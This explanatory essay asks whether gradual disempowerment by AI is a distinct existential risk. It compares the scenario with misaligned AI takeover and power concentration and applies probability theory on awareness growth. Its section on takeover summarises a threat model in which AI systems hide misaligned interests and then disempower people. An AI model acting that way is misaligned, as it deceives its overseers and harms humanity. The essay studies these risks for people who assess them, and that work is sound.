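# Whether gradual disempowerment is a new AI risk or a relabeled existing one

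## Gradual disempowerment and the two risks it is compared with

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which humanity permanently loses its influence over society as AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors proposed the idea in January 2025 and presented it later that year at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), claims that even incremental progress in AI could permanently disempower humanity, and counts that as an existential catastrophe.

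Tom Davidson studies how small groups might use AI to seize power. In his reply to the paper, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he calls the scenario a "useful lens" on two already recognized risks, misalignment and power concentration, but does not consider it an important risk of its own. He thinks the most convincing versions either require misaligned AI systems or leave some humans firmly in charge.

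This disagreement affects estimates of the total risk. Suppose a reader has already estimated the probability that AI systems take over and the probability that a small group of people takes over with AI's help. If Davidson is right, the reader can learn a good deal from the paper and still leave the total almost unchanged. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the total is too low unless the reader had already allowed for their scenario in some other way.

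### What people would lose

The causal argument is that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they depended on people's work and cooperation, and that AI removes this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have less influence over what happens around them. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs and could die. *Position* says in its lay summary that human flourishing takes substantial resources, so a global and permanent loss of influence could plausibly lead to extinction.

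Relative disempowerment is harder to judge because it need not involve suffering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or ruin civilization, calls such a state permanent disempowerment only if people have lost both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of ever regaining it. Formal authority can survive both losses. For example, a parliament may keep passing laws long after its votes have stopped making much difference.

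The word "gradual" can mislead, because a process that is gradual compared with an overnight takeover could still be quick by the standards of ordinary politics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* likens the word to "slow takeoff", an older term for AI progress that is slow only compared with a sudden leap.

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have held. People can live through one, so a prosperous but powerless humanity might qualify. Whether it does depends partly on values. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice focused on large global problems, acknowledges in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society run by benevolent AI systems. Humanity might also decide to cede the future to AI systems it considers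 worthy descendants. 80,000 Hours worries about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. Davidson goes further and thinks that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Someone can therefore expect humans to give up nearly every important decision and still think an existential catastrophe is unlikely.

In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, estimated a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. His estimate does not show what probability he would have given if he had never thought of gradual disempowerment. Davidson and the paper's authors disagree about the difference between those two figures.

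### Takeover and power concentration

In an AI takeover, power-seeking AI systems take control from humans against their will. The usual explanation is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what the people it serves want. In the standard version, which 80,000 Hours also describes, the systems develop interests that conflict with humanity's without their makers noticing. They hide those interests and eventually use superior planning to disempower people or drive them extinct.

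Misalignment includes failures short of takeover, such as a system that keeps people scrolling against their own better judgement. How much else it includes is disputed. Replying to Davidson in the comments, Kulveit denied that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment scenario rely on misalignment if "aligned" means roughly that the AI does what its developer wants and approves. He would agree that they do if "aligned" meant something as demanding as carrying out what all of humanity would want on full reflection. Part of the disagreement over whether gradual disempowerment "is just misalignment" arises because people have different standards of alignment in mind.

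Under power concentration, a very small number of humans remain in charge. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, describes it in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* as a small group using AI to gain huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else. People might seize power deliberately, as in an AI-enabled coup, where a would-be ruler uses AI systems to do work that once required loyal soldiers and officials. Others might become so rich that governments accommodate them or that they outgrow the rest of the world. Most people might also lose the ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest, either because powerful people interfere or without anyone intending it.

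Hadshar lists power grabs, "gradual disempowerment dynamics" and the "intelligence curse" as ways to end up with extreme power concentration, and she wants to better understand their relative importance. The intelligence curse is the weakening of a state's incentive to look after citizens whose labor it no longer needs. In her account, gradual disempowerment can therefore be a cause of power concentration as well as an alternative to it. She also reports that people who work on power concentration disagree about what it covers. Some worry about one ruler or a handful, others about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power, and some count an AI takeover as another case of it.

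The two older risks also overlap. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check.

How new gradual disempowerment looks depends on what it is compared with. Kulveit and colleagues compare their scenario with abrupt takeover, and it does look different, since it involves no betrayal or sudden jump in capability. Davidson also compares it with power concentration, and then much less about the scenario looks distinctive. A commenter under the paper's original announcement, *Gradual disempowerment*, had the same reaction. The commenter accepted that society serves human interests because it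 depends on human labor and thought, but expected that replacing these with AI would more likely leave power with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AI, than disempower everyone.

### Four senses of "new"

People who argue over whether gradual disempowerment is new may be disagreeing about a name, a mechanism, an outcome or a probability.

The name is new and has caught on. CBS News covered it in October 2026 under the headline "The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop". The 80,000 Hours catalogue of world problems lists "Power-seeking AI systems" and "Extreme power concentration" as core problems and gives gradual disempowerment a separate entry among its emerging priorities. A name can bring attention and funding, but it is not evidence of how likely the risk is, and a separate entry does not rule out overlap with the other two.

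A mechanism would be new if it led to disaster by steps the older accounts leave out. There is more agreement on this than the tone of the debate suggests. Davidson accepts that people could lose power without any AI system seeking it, and calls that possibility understudied. He also accepts that markets, competition and cultural change could concentrate power while the elite merely lets them run. He writes that the outcome would be similar to that of a power grab, "but the mechanism is very different."

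A distinct mechanism can still be improbable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats gradual scenarios as a separate class and groups the Kulveit paper with Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of lesser AI harms that accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

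The claim to novelty is weaker for the outcome, which would have to be an end state that neither takeover nor power concentration produces. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it means to lose control to AI, places Kulveit and colleagues alongside a 2024 work by Bales on disempowerment through AI takeover. One mechanism Bales discusses is "disenfranchisement", in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. That is close to the end state of gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment might still be distinctive if it leads to a world where no human controls its direction, including the rich and heads of government, and no AI system ever set out to replace them. A single measure of "human influence" can miss this because it may not record how influence is distributed. For example, humans may still have full control of a society in which eleven people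 decide everything, even though nearly all of its democracy is gone.

Added probability is the sense of "new" that matters here, because the dispute is over whether a person who takes the scenario seriously should raise their total credence in an AI catastrophe. Suppose someone gives 10% to takeover and 5% to lasting power concentration, and treats the two as exclusive, for a total of 15%. After reading the paper, they give gradual disempowerment 4%. If all of that 4% consists of futures they had already counted as takeover or concentration, the total stays at 15%. If it consists entirely of futures they had counted as safe, the total rises to 19%. Either total is possible even if the paper is right about every mechanism it describes.

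The other senses are relevant to that sum but don't settle it. A new mechanism raises the total only if it operates in futures where the older mechanisms would have failed, or makes the older ones more likely to succeed. A new outcome would be stronger evidence, because an end state that fits neither older category can't already be counted in either figure, though a cautious forecaster may have set aside some probability for "other". Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment is solved, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He therefore disagrees with the paper about how large the addition should be, though neither puts it at zero.

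### One country, several classifications

In a hypothetical country, banks and freight companies begin to replace staff with AI systems. Their profits rise, so competitors do the same. When one board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, the company's share price collapses, which deters other boards from trying. (80,000 Hours uses a similar episode to illustrate the handover.) The tax ministry comes to collect most of its revenue from AI-run companies and very little from wages. Other ministries use AI to draft laws and to run pensions and hospitals, until no official understands those systems well enough to change them. Elections continue, and every household receives a payment that leaves it better off than households were two generations earlier. Each AI system does what the company or ministry that installed it asked for.

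Twenty years in, voters elect a government that promises to move electricity and land from data centers to housing. The ministry's AI systems correctly predict that the plan would shrink the tax base and push companies abroad, so the government drops it, and the next government does not propose it.

Kulveit and colleagues would call this gradual disempowerment, though for now only relative. No one has seized anything, but the voters have lost power over a matter they care about. If the household payment later shrinks because neither companies nor ministries have much reason to maintain it, the disempowerment becomes absolute.

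Davidson would want to know more about the AI systems and the people at the top. If the systems pursue revenue in ways that their own users would reject if they understood the results, the story is about a mild form of misalignment that involves no grab for power. If the owners of the largest companies and a few ministers could still have redirected the electricity if they had wanted to, it is about power concentration. The invented country would look the same to ordinary people in either case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future much like the second case, in which voters are content because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

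On another view, the country has not yet suffered a catastrophe but has become much more vulnerable to one. A commenter on Davidson's post observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people stayed economically indispensable. In the invented country, the economy no longer needs them. If an AI system or an ambitious minister took control in year thirty, that would be a takeover or a coup, and the preceding decades of automation would have made it more likely to succeed.

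The story fits all of these readings because it leaves out what would have happened if the most powerful people in the country had agreed to change course. Kulveit answers that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation often serves it more than they control it, so an agreement among such leaders might have achieved little. Davidson expects that a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers would see the loss coming and could coordinate to stop it.

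## How a newly described scenario can change a risk estimate

Someone who reads the story of the invented country learns nothing about any real country, but may still come away thinking AI is more dangerous than they had supposed. Philosophers and economists have studied whether such a change of mind can be rational, and how large it should be, as a general problem about probability, mostly using other examples.

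In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use the term "awareness growth" for when a person comes to consider a new possibility without learning that anything is true. They count people as aware of a possibility only if they could immediately take it into account in a decision, with no further evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect because they lacked the science to conceive of it. A person choosing a career can also be unaware of its effects on their health, simply because health has slipped their mind. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the career case. Nobody needed a new concept to understand that companies and states might stop needing workers, but a forecaster adding up AI risks could easily have left that possibility out.

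Just becoming aware of an idea can change what people believe. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a mathematician who becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and learns nothing else. The mathematician may then try different methods of proof and hold different views about what is true.

### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

Bayesians represent a person's beliefs as credences, numbers from 0 to 1 that obey the laws of probability. If someone thinks that exactly one of several possibilities must be true, their credences in those possibilities add up to 1. When they learn that a proposition A is true, the standard rule, conditionalization, sets their new credence P⁺ in any proposition B equal to their old credence in B given A:

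P⁺(B) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, applies this to the politics of a friend called Jan. Suppose a person assigns a probability of 3/12 to Jan being liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative, and then learns that Jan is not conservative. The person divides the 7/12 between liberal and centrist in proportion to their earlier probabilities, which raises them to 3/5 and 2/5 and keeps liberal one and a half times as likely as centrist.

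Now suppose the person learns nothing about Jan but acquires a new concept, "leftist", for a fourth kind of political view. The formula requires an old credence that Jan is a leftist, and the person has none. They can't treat the missing credence as zero, because conditionalization never raises a credence from zero. They would have to keep ruling out that Jan is a leftist, whatever they later learned.

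Steele and Stefánsson attribute the problem to a change in the set of possibilities. Their article *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, on which parts of the book rest, points out that conditionalization moves probability around within a fixed set, whereas awareness growth replaces the set. Learning a fact normally rules out some ways the world might be, but thinking of something new adds to them.

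### Splitting a category and adding one

The list of possibilities can grow in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a trip to the cinema. A person knows that tonight's film is foreign and thinks it must be a thriller or a comedy, in either French or German, which makes four possibilities. If they realize that the dialogue might be easy or difficult to follow, each of the four splits in two. This is refinement, because every new possibility is a more detailed version of an old one. If they realize instead that the film might be a drama, they add a French drama and a German drama to the list. This is expansion, because the new possibilities fall outside the genres they had considered.

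A forecaster may have considered only takeover and power concentration as ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Davidson's reading of gradual disempowerment mostly refines that list by describing in more detail how misaligned systems or a small elite might gain control. On Kulveit's reading, some gradual disempowerment futures belong to neither category, so the list was incomplete. The forecaster can accept each reading for different versions of the scenario, and so both refine and expand the list.

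### Keeping the old ratios

Two economists proposed the rule that most of the later literature argues about. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2013, require people to keep the ratios between their old credences when their awareness grows. If A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other and both had some probability, then

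P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

The name comes from the similarity to ordinary updating, where if evidence rules out one possibility, the probabilities of the others rise in proportion to their size. When a new possibility is added, the probabilities of the existing ones fall, also in proportion to their size.

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) recounts a weather example from the philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends a close relative of the rule. A person gives a 0.4 probability to tomorrow being rainy and cold and 0.1 to it being snowy and cold. It then occurs to them that it might be misty. Under the rule, they can lower both probabilities to give some to mist, but a rainy, cold day must remain four times as likely as a snowy, cold one. In the simpler case of refinement, someone who gave 0.2 to a cold and cloudy day and then thinks of humidity divides that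 0.2 between humid and dry and leaves their other probabilities unchanged.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They assume that if two bets pay differently only in futures a person had already considered, and pay the same in the newly discovered ones, the discovery should not change which bet the person prefers. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility and a stable attitude to risk, this implies that the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. The result is attractive in simple cases. For example, realizing that tonight's film could be a drama seems to be no reason to change the odds that it is French rather than German.

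The rule does not determine how much probability the new scenario should get. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not supply people's starting probabilities either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption to narrow the range of permitted answers. Without such an assumption, the rule does not help a forecaster who has just read about gradual disempowerment choose between 0.3% and 30%. It only determines how much their other figures shrink once they have chosen.

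### When the old ratios should change

The rule can fail when the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between two old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, a woman tells her partner that she has to work late, and the partner then sees her walk into their best friend's house. The partner becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another acquaintance then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. The partner has seen nothing new, but rationally should now lower the probability of an affair relative to that of warm friendship, because a party would explain why friends were being secretive.

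Their example from physics has the same form. Nineteenth-century physicists could compare the hypothesis that everyone measures the same speed of light with the hypothesis that the measurement depends on the observer's speed, even though they had never considered special relativity. After Einstein proposed the theory and they came to accept it, their relative confidence in the two hypotheses changed.

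Refinement can also change the ratios. Suppose the filmgoer who has just thought of language difficulty also considers the cinema's owner rather simple-minded, so an easy film now seems more likely than a difficult one. The filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy, even though no genre has been added to the list.

Steele and Stefánsson answer several defenses of the rule. One is that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the party has come up, so no old ratio has changed. But if every new idea replaces all the old propositions, the rule no longer constrains anybody. Another is that the filmgoer should have expected an easy film all along and has merely corrected a lapse. Steele and Stefánsson agree that the filmgoer already had most of what the inference needed, but the filmgoer had not thought of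 language as one of the ways a film can be difficult, and only awareness growth supplied that thought.

The most interesting defense of fixed ratios divides the experience into two events. First the person becomes aware of the new possibility and all the ratios stay fixed; then they learn something further and the ratios move. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing would prompt the second change. That seems right for the surprise party, but less clearly right for someone who reads a long paper about AI, which contains arguments and historical evidence as well as a scenario. Some of the reader's change of mind may be ordinary learning rather than an effect of the scenario's description.

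Under a weaker principle, people would keep their old credences on the supposition that their old list was complete. In the refinement case this is still equivalent to reverse Bayesianism, because splitting categories never shows the list to be incomplete, so the film example is a counterexample to it as well. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the weaker principle holds for expansion. They conclude more generally that there is no clear line between the credences that awareness growth affects and those it doesn't. In economics, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosen the original model by allowing a discovery to rule out states that the person had previously thought possible.

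Pettigrew describes someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and assigns a probability of one third to each of liberal, centrist and conservative. The person then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberal and classical, and assigns a quarter to each of the four positions, which raises the probability that Jan is liberal from a third to a half. Pettigrew thinks this can be reasonable, since the person would have divided their credence this way if they had known of all four positions from the start. The same reasoning applied to AI would let anyone raise the probability of takeover by describing several varieties of it. This reasoning has some force only for a person with no other information, and few people who publish risk estimates would say they are in that position.

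Conditionalization is the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Pettigrew applies the main arguments for it to awareness growth, in which people become aware of possibilities they hadn't considered, and finds that the arguments no longer lead to the same conclusion. Some support no constraint on how people revise their beliefs, some support a modest one, and some support one that Pettigrew considers implausibly strict. People have much more latitude in revising their beliefs after a new idea than after new evidence.

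### The tenant and the coin

Mahtani's counterexamples concern a less obvious difficulty, which matters most for adding up AI risks. In *The Other Tenant*, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. You know that Bob is a tenant and have not thought of any other, so you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant.

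If every old ratio has to stay the same, "a tenant" and "Bob" must remain equally likely, so the second tenant gets a probability of zero. Applying the rule only to possibilities that exclude each other gives the same result. The landlord and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover all the cases, so they stay at 0.5 each. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which again leaves zero for the second tenant. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely but lower both, say to 0.4 each, and give the second tenant 0.2. The probability that some tenant is singing then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

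*The Other Tails* has the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you assign a probability of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign 0.5 to the lion as well. Then you become aware that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. If you responded as you did to the singer, you would assign 0.4 to heads, 0.4 to the lion and 0.2 to Stonehenge, and you would absurdly expect a fair coin to come up tails 60% of the time. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability of Stonehenge should come entirely from the 0.5 you had assigned to the lion.

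In the flat example, the ratio between your credences in the specific possibilities (landlord and Bob) should stay the same, whereas in the coin example the ratio between the broad ones (heads and tails) should. Your starting credences and the logical relations were the same in both cases, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule looks able to give both answers.

On Mahtani's account, your attitude towards things you have never consciously considered can vary. Suppose you learn for certain that a second tenant is in the shower. If this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, you will be mildly surprised. If you have stayed with Bob and the landlord many times in their small flat and neither has ever mentioned anyone else, you will be astonished. You had no conscious opinion about a second tenant in either case, but your reactions show that you were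 more open to the idea in the first. Mahtani thinks people may even have had credences in such possibilities all along. A forecaster who meets gradual disempowerment for the first time can make a similar check. If they react with "of course, that could happen as well", their old estimate may already have allowed for it.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) tries to repair reverse Bayesianism in response to these cases by separating awareness growth into two stages. In awareness revision, the person works out how the new set of possibilities relates to the old one and which old propositions carry over. In belief extension, they assign credences, applying a reformulated ratio rule to the propositions that carried over. With the coin, a person might decide that "heads" and "tails" survive intact and that "lion" had been their way of picturing tails. In the flat, they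 might decide that "Bob" survives and that "a tenant" had been another label for him. The first stage settles how the possibilities fit together without changing any probabilities, so this account differs from the two-event account that Steele and Stefánsson reject.

Roussos's model leaves people to choose what to carry over from their earlier estimate. Roussos recommends choosing conservatively, by preserving earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities wherever the newly discovered scenario has not affected it. To do this, a forecaster needs to remember whether they began with an overall probability of AI catastrophe and divided it among separate routes, or estimated each route and added them up.

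### Leaving room for "something else"

Much of the difficulty would vanish if people always kept some credence in a catch-all category for "something else". The catch-all would already cover any newly described possibility, so they would only need to separate that possibility from it.

Many philosophers distrust this solution because they see no principled way to decide how large the catch-all should be. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) traces the complaint to Salmon, who in 1990 wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability". A physicist in 1890 could compare how well two known theories fitted the evidence, but had no clear way to judge the fit of a theory that nobody had written down. Steele and Stefánsson add that "everything else" makes sense only against a complete set of possibilities, which a person with limited awareness lacks. They accept that people can hold credences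 in such vague propositions, but deny that rationality has been shown to require it.

De Canson replies that people often know something useful about a catch-all category even when they can't list its contents. Someone given a wrapped book may have thought of novels and poetry but never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories were later rejected can be fairly confident that the true theory hasn't been formulated yet. Named categories can also be harder to judge than the catch-all. The person given the book may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poetry. A lay person may understand two rival physics theories no better than "some other theory", so a lack of understanding can't be what distinguishes catch-alls from other categories.

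De Canson also argues that the catch-all needs no special justification as a device for coping with future surprises, because anyone whose beliefs follow the laws of probability and who has a credence in "a novel or poetry" already has one in "neither". On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, which means learning to tell apart possibilities that were previously lumped together. When the person hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as poetry might split into verse and prose poems.

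This account suits risk estimates well because a forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100% even when some possible futures haven't been described. But it helps only people who gave the catch-all a probability above zero. A forecaster who was certain that AI could cause a catastrophe only through takeover or concentration has no catch-all probability to split, and conditionalization can't raise a probability from zero.

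The catch-all need not shrink as people discover what was in it. Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) extends their earlier model by adding an outcome that means "none of the above", and it lets credence in further surprises fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. When explorers mapped a region, fewer unknown regions remained. The discovery of DNA's structure answered some old questions but raised so many new ones that biologists had reason to think their ignorance had grown. The paper also compares a medicine that doctors have prescribed for years with one that has just won approval. It is reasonable to expect more unforeseen side effects from the new one, even though nobody can name them, and advanced AI is more like the new medicine.

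### One estimate revised in several ways

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to AI takeover, 5% to lasting power concentration and 2% to any other AI catastrophe, treating the three as mutually exclusive. The total risk is 17%. A second forecaster gives the same chances to takeover and concentration but has no "other" category, so the total risk is 15% and the remaining 85% goes to no catastrophe. Both then read about gradual disempowerment. The table lists several ways they might respond, using invented percentages.

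| Response | Takeover | Concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Other | No catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First forecaster, before reading** | 10 | 5 | – | 2 | 83 | **17** |
| Relabels part of the older routes | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 83 | **17** |
| Carves it out of "other" | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 83 | **17** |
| Raises takeover | 12 | 5 | – | 2 | 81 | **19** |
| **Second forecaster, before reading** | 10 | 5 | – | – | 85 | **15** |
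| Keeps all the old ratios | 9.7 | 4.85 | 3 | – | 82.45 | **17.55** |
| Holds the total fixed | 8 | 4 | 3 | – | 85 | **15** |
| Takes it from "no catastrophe" | 10 | 5 | 3 | – | 82 | **18** |

If the first forecaster decides that every convincing version of the scenario ends with misaligned AI systems or a few people in control, the scenario is a new name for futures they had already counted. They may want to list it on a separate line and move 3% there from the older two, but the total stays at 17%.

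The total also stays at 17% if the scenario falls outside the older routes but is the sort of thing the forecaster's 2% for "other" was meant to cover. Davidson guesses that such futures are ten times less likely than the two older risks, which would put them at 1.5% here, within that 2%. A forecaster who thinks the scenario deserves 3% outside the older routes has to take at least one point from somewhere else. If that point comes from "no catastrophe", the total rises to 18%.

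The total can also rise if the forecaster, having overlooked one slow route to disaster, suspects that they have overlooked more. They may then put "other" back up to 2% after taking 1.5 points out of it, which makes the total 18.5%. As in the DNA case, the discovery makes them think there is more they don't know.

The second forecaster has no reserve. If they give the new scenario 3% and follow reverse Bayesianism, they multiply every other probability by 0.97. Takeover falls to 9.7%, concentration to 4.85% and no catastrophe to 82.45%. The total risk of catastrophe rises from 15% to 17.55%, which is less than three percentage points because 0.45 of a point came from the older catastrophes. In general, giving a new kind of catastrophe a probability q in this way raises an old total T by q(1 − T).

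A forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 15% may have started with that total, as an overall judgement about how often a technology this powerful goes badly wrong, and only afterwards divided it between the two routes they could think of, takeover and concentration of power. In that case, learning about a third route, gradual disempowerment, is no reason to raise the total. If the forecaster gives the new route 3%, that 3% comes out of their estimates for the other two, and the total stays at 15%.

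De Canson's view suggests another reading, in which the forecaster called the 85% "no catastrophe" after checking only that those futures contained neither a takeover nor a concentration of power. If so, the 85% was a catch-all with a misleading label. Taking 3% out of it leaves the estimates for takeover and concentration unchanged and raises the total risk of catastrophe to 18%. The same starting figures and the same 3% can therefore lead to 15%, 17.55% or 18%, depending on what the forecaster meant by them.

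A newly described scenario can also change the total without being assigned any probability itself. Suppose the first forecaster does not regard gradual loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself, but comes to think that it would leave people less able to resist a takeover. They raise takeover from 10% to 12% and take the two points from "no catastrophe", which brings the total to 19%. Takeover used to be twice as likely as concentration and is now 2.4 times as likely, and this change in the ratio violates reverse Bayesianism. The change is still justified if the scenario really does bear more on takeover than on concentration, for the same reason that the thought of a surprise party should change the odds on an affair.

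These cases yield a test. A newly described scenario adds to the total only the probability that lies outside both older routes and was not already in the catch-all, plus any increase that it causes in the older routes. As a sum,

change in total = N − C + R,

where N is the probability of gradual disempowerment outside takeover and power concentration, C is the part of N that "other" had already covered, and R is the change in the probability of the two older routes. R can be negative, as it is when the second forecaster keeps the old ratios: 3 − 0 − 0.45 gives the rise of 2.55 points. A forecaster who also refills "other" has to add that amount separately.

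The probability someone gives gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't show how much it adds to their total risk estimate. If the first forecaster gives it 6%, three of those points might be takeovers and concentrations of power that they had already counted, and one might have been in "other", which leaves two new points. If the scenario also persuades them to raise takeover by a point, their total goes from 17% to 20%. The number for "other" is the hardest to recover because it depends on what the forecaster had in mind before they read about the scenario, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

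## The view that it is a separate route to catastrophe

Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud base their case for a separate route to catastrophe on six claims. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and comments on these claims in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*.

### The six claims

The first claim is that economies, governments and other large systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences. They mostly reward and produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. The second claim is that people keep these systems aligned both explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

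In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave the example of Canada's COVID lockdowns. He thinks public health officials would have preferred longer ones, but the government had to shorten them because the economy needed people at work. In his view, nobody had to win an election to force that change. Public impatience might explain the shorter lockdowns equally well, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

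The third claim is that both kinds of steering weaken as the systems depend less on human work and thought, and that the systems may then drift away from what people want. The fourth claim is that some incentives are already bad for people, and AI systems may follow them more effectively than people do. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor, but a producer who switches to long educational videos would lose views even if every producer had a better assistant.

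The fifth claim is that these systems depend on one another, so problems in one can worsen problems in the others. The sixth is that if several of them drift away from human interests together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

### Wages and consumer demand

Wages give ordinary households some say over what the economy produces, because companies compete for the money households spend. If AI systems do the work, households lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what households want. Even if people got richer and spent more, their share of all spending could shrink, because companies run by AI would increasingly buy from and sell to each other.

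Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by saying that there is no fixed amount of work, and that even a much less productive worker can trade profitably with a more productive one. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks employing people could become more trouble than it is worth, just as few employers would want to hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. Once AI systems are better surgeons than people, a hospital that lets a person operate will look reckless, even if its managers like people. Investors would also have less reason to pay for education. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that machines might eventually do any human job for less than it costs to feed a person, in which case people could still find work at some wage, but not one they could live on.

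Gradual disempowerment could start before AI systems replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient and outcompete people working without AI, but their work expresses different values, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

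### Producers and carriers of culture

Until recently, people created all culture and passed it to each other. That put some limit on how harmful culture could become, because groups with sufficiently bad norms tended to lose out to their neighbors. Duvenaud thinks wealth and a shared global culture have already weakened this check. AI weakens it further because AI systems can write songs and arguments in place of people and pass ideas to each other, so an idea could spread widely without appealing to many people.

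Duvenaud mentions OpenAI's attempt in August 2025 to retire its model GPT-4o. Protests from the many users who had become attached to the model persuaded the company to keep it available. Duvenaud concedes that this was not disempowerment, since users got the model they wanted. But it does show that people will campaign for an AI system to receive resources, and he expects such campaigns to grow into demands for AI rights.

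The cultural mechanism is the least developed of the three and depends heavily on the economic one. As long as people have money to spend, someone will profit from making culture they like. Duvenaud accepts this too, but he worries that the human market would become a small niche beside a much larger and faster exchange among machines, and that people would have little power to protect it.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

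A government needs people to pay taxes, fight, keep order, and carry out its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens.

The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It says most of their citizens live in abject poverty, but that is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is a better example of relative disempowerment because many citizens live comfortably but have very little say in politics. Duvenaud contrasts it with Norway, where a strong democracy was in place before the oil money arrived and has shared the wealth widely. Oil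 revenue evidently doesn't force a government to neglect its people. But even an oil state needs soldiers and clerks, so neither country shows what happens when a state can do without people altogether.

Soldiers can limit how force is used because they can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems because not doing so would look irresponsible. It notes that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for the same kind of disobedience.

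Officials can refuse or delay too, and they know how government works. If AI systems take over their work, the state could become effective but lack democratic participation, which Jedlička, summarizing the paper, calls a "techno-bureaucratic state". Duvenaud expects politicians to become conduits for their AI advisers, and at first to serve voters better as a result. Later, voters may keep electing candidates who promise to put people back in charge but have no workable way of doing it.

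Mowshowitz thinks the link between taxation and representation matters less than the threat of withdrawing cooperation. People can strike or rebel, and rulers know this would leave them with nobody to do the work. He thinks the main thing missing from the paper's third claim is people's ability to rebel physically.

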